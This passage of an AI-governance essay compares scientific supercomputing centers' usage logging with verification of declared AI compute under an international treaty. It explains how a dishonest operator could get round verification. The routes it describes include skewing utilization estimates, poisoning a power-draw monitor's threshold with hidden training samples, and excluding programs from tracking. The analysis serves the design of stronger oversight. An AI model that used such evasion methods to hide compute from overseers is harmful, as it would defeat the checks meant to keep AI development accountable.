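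Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters for counting the hours that chips were active. Converting declared work into chip-hours is harder. One of their methods uses the formula

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The Verifier has to estimate this share. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips achieves 50% but the Verifier assumes 40%. Declared work that occupies 80% of the chips' time will then seem to explain all of it, since 0.8 × 50/40 = 1. The Prover has 2,000 chips left for something else, and the books balance.

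If the Verifier assumes a high figure instead, honest operators can seem to have chips missing. For example, a cluster that achieves 40% will seem to have 2,000 chips missing if the Verifier assumes 50%. Baker and colleagues prefer to estimate high, and suggest that the Verifier could help slow operators run their software more efficiently.

Power meters could narrow the uncertainty, but not enough by themselves. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate that, in the worst case, a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. Re-running the declared work and imposing further restrictions could reduce that limit to about 6%, which is still 600 chips out of 10,000.

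Accounting and re-execution therefore depend on each other, because a Prover could report work that never happened if nothing were re-executed, and could omit real work if there were no accounting.

### The two settings compared

| | Scientific center | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the recorder | The center, which has little reason to falsify other people's jobs | The Prover, unless the recorder is in a device that both sides have checked |
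| What counts as complete | Enough use to support a purchase or a report | So little unexplained use that a violation wouldn't fit in it |
| What a record is checked against | Lists of known names, and sometimes the user's memory | Re-runs, physical measurements and total chip-hours |
| How secrets are protected | Removing users' identities before publication | Hashes, and sealed facilities that release little more than "pass" or "fail" |
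| What follows a gap | A row labeled "Unknown", and perhaps an email to the user | Questions, then an investigation, and in extreme cases a shutdown |

A treaty could most easily use the parts of the centers' practice that don't depend on any of these differences.

### What a treaty could borrow

Record formats are the simplest example. XALT writes its records in JSON, a common text format with labeled fields. In September 2015, TACC began publishing such records from Stampede, listing the nodes, executables and libraries that each user's jobs had used. Anyone could analyze them without TACC's software. A Verifier inspecting data centers in several countries would want to analyze records without needing each operator's software, and a common format would also make it obvious when an operator had left a required field blank.

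An AI record would need different fields from a supercomputing center's usage record. It would have to list checkpoints, data, random seeds and chip-hours, and for exact re-runs of a language model, it would also have to show which requests the model had processed together. In its documentation for the published data, TACC states what the data leaves out, including jobs that didn't use MPI, and this practice is worth copying. A treaty could require such a statement, so that an operator who excluded something without mentioning it would be making a false declaration.

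Low overhead should carry over too. The first library tracker was designed to add nothing to a program's run time. According to the slides for *Software Usage on Cray Systems across Three Centers (NICS, ORNL and CSCS)*, it caused only a marginal delay when users linked or launched a program. Records of AI work would be much bigger, but the work itself also costs much more to run. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text that users send to a large model costs on the order of 0.01% as much as running the model on it.

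This applies to keeping records, not to checking them. A center's staff can match millions of job steps with a script, but a Verifier would need inspectors, trusted chips and secure buildings. An operator would therefore have a weak case for complaining about the cost of logging, but might be justified in complaining about the cost of verification as a whole.

A Verifier could save some of that work by keeping a library of fuzzy hashes of the programs it had already examined, so that inspectors would only need to look at what had changed. But the Verifier would have to build each program from source code it had read, rather than accept a program file and a description of it from the Prover.

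Fuzzy hashes also reveal how similar two programs are, which matters little at a university. Jakobsche and Ciorba consider them good for privacy because staff don't have to read users' files. But a company might not want a rival government to learn that its new training program closely resembles the old one. Cankaya and colleagues' device uses ordinary cryptographic hashes, which don't reveal similarity.

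### Checking declarations against behavior

Checking a job's name against its behavior looks like the most valuable practice to carry over. Scher and Thiergart recommend recording a "signature" of permitted work, such as its pattern of power use, while an inspector confirms what code is running. Afterwards, the inspector monitors only the power use. They are optimistic partly because, in experiments, researchers have identified programs on scientific machines by their power use.

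Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, points out that those experiments assumed an honest operator, and tests the idea against a dishonest one. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model was fitted to recordings of the declared work, which was either running a small language model or sitting idle, with no examples of AI training.

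The model then monitored a day of recordings in which Kimpson had hidden short bursts of training among the declared work. It detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is better evidence than the scientific centers could provide, because the model needed no prior description of the cheating.

The evidence also comes from a single GPU. If 10,000 GPUs each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the Verifier would receive over 1,100 an hour. The Verifier could presumably ignore alarms that didn't involve many chips at once, since a large training run would involve many.

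The method depends heavily on the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. These false alarms would be a nuisance, but they would show the Verifier that something was wrong. Mistakes that produced no alarms were more dangerous. In one test, Kimpson used idle periods to set the alarm threshold even though the model had not learned what idling looked like. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts.

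A Prover could deliberately cause the same kind of failure by secretly training during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the threshold, the monitor completely stopped detecting one of the disguised runs.

A Verifier can test whether a monitor misses training by running known training jobs and checking that the monitor flags them, much as NERSC ran test jobs to see whether its import tracker lost messages. This test would have caught the failure with idle periods, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not have exposed the 18 added samples, because in that case the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training and missed only disguised training. To detect that failure, the Verifier would need to disguise test jobs as well.

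### What depends on an honest operator

The centers' methods for controlling the recorder would not carry over to verification. XALT's documentation lists as an advantage that each site can easily choose which programs to track. A Prover could use the same settings to skip every program in one directory, and the remaining records would all be true. Every argument here that relies on a log assumes a tamper-resistant one. Such a log would stop the Prover from editing records later, but it would not recover records that XALT never made.

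This is why the proposals focus so heavily on the recorder itself. On chip-based designs, Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that replacing 4 million AI chips with safer ones could cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips are easier to replace but collect less information.

Sampling is a more complicated case, because a Verifier would use it too. TACC's version of XALT decides at random whether to record a short run, and the information about unrecorded runs is lost. In Cankaya and colleagues' proposal, a device fingerprints all the traffic and the Verifier chooses a sample to check afterwards, so the Prover has to commit to the whole record before learning which parts will be checked.

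Recording everything isn't always possible. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on the links between AI servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep a random sample. A sample might be acceptable if the target is large enough. If a tap keeps one message in a million and a training run sends a billion, the sample will contain about 1,000 of the run's messages on average, and the chance that it contains none is practically zero. TACC's sampling, by contrast, can miss all of a researcher's 10,000 short runs. TACC also publishes its rules. That is admirable for a public center, but a Prover could use such rules to stay under the threshold.

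Tolerance of unidentified use carries over to verification even less well. On Blue Waters, according to Jones and colleagues, library tracking gave complete data for 51% of node-hours in 2014 and 2015, and partial data for another 31%. After the center switched to XALT, only 4% of node-hours had XALT data. The analysts could still write a useful report because the launcher's log named most of the programs. Nobody had to explain the missing library data, and the center had no reason to require an explanation.

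SIREN, the tracking tool on LUMI, is designed to tolerate some data loss. It sends its messages without checking that they arrive, so that a fault in the tracker can't interfere with anyone's research. Jakobsche and colleagues found that about 0.02% of jobs had missing fields as a result. Under a treaty, an operator could cause such losses on purpose. Cankaya and colleagues' device sits in the path of the traffic, so if the device failed, the data center would presumably lose its connection rather than its records.

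Even an honest Prover would routinely have gaps in its records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from the failure rate Meta reported when training Llama 3, that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A Verifier could not treat each of them as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that it first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site or job, and then demand more intrusive access. In an emergency, it could ask the Prover to switch the cluster off. The centers probably offer less guidance on how to respond to gaps than on any other part of a treaty, since they usually do no more than ask about an "unknown" job.

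### Could a treaty require registered software?

A treaty could forbid unidentified use by making operators register every program in advance and block all others, which would eliminate the "Unknown" row. Scher and Thiergart describe one version, an allow list. An international authority would approve something as specific as running one Llama model on one type of Nvidia server and issue the code for it. The chips would run nothing else. In a stricter version, a regulator would approve each workload before it started.

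An allow list resembles the restricted version of Unix that American developers worked on in the 1990s. Judging by counts from real machines, an allow list would suit research centers badly.

No center seems to have published a total for the distinct programs and versions on its machine, but the partial figures are large. Kraken's staff maintained close to 800 combinations of package, version and compiler, not counting software users had built themselves. On LUMI, one volunteer ran 175 versions of the climate model ICON in less than three months, or about two a day. If 20 of LUMI's roughly 200 monthly users did the same, the authority would have to process about 40 registrations a day from them alone.

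Software could register programs automatically, but then nobody would have examined them, and the register would only be a longer list of names. The authority could instead approve a family of similar versions at once. It would then have to decide how much a program may change before it needs a new approval, and a Prover could hide something in the allowed changes.

Some of these problems would be smaller at an AI company. A data center that only serves finished models to customers might run a few programs for weeks at a time, so an allow list could work reasonably well there. But teams that develop new models change their code constantly, and the parties to an agreement would most want to monitor those teams. The problems might be greatest at scientific centers. An agreement that covered clusters with thousands of AI chips could include LUMI, which has about 12,000 GPUs and runs climate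 models.

A complete register of programs would also not show whether the Prover had trained a prohibited model. Even if the register listed only one training program, the Prover could use it to train either a small model or a prohibited one, depending on the data and settings. The Prover could also hide finished weights in the training data, and a register of code would not reveal them.

The authority could register the data and settings too, but a registration that specifies the code, the data and the size of the run is a workload declaration made in advance. The Verifier would have to check it by the same methods as any other declaration. The one advantage of advance approval is that the Verifier can object before the work is done.

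Something must also enforce the rule. If only the scheduler checks the register, an administrator can avoid the check by starting a program without the scheduler. The chips could check it instead, but they would need security features that can withstand attacks by a government. Scher and Thiergart estimated that suitable hardware would take two to five years to develop.

A more practical rule would limit unregistered use instead of banning it. Where large jobs use most of the node-hours, as they did on Blue Waters, operators could register those jobs and leave researchers free to experiment with small ones. The limit should be a fixed number of chip-hours, not a percentage. A 2% allowance would be 200 chips in a cluster of 10,000 but 2,000 in a cluster of 100,000, enough for the kind of project that Baker and colleagues want to cover.

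The limit would also have to apply to the combined total across each operator's data centers. Otherwise, ten sites with an allowance of 200 chips each would provide the same 2,000 chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make it easier to use the sites as one.
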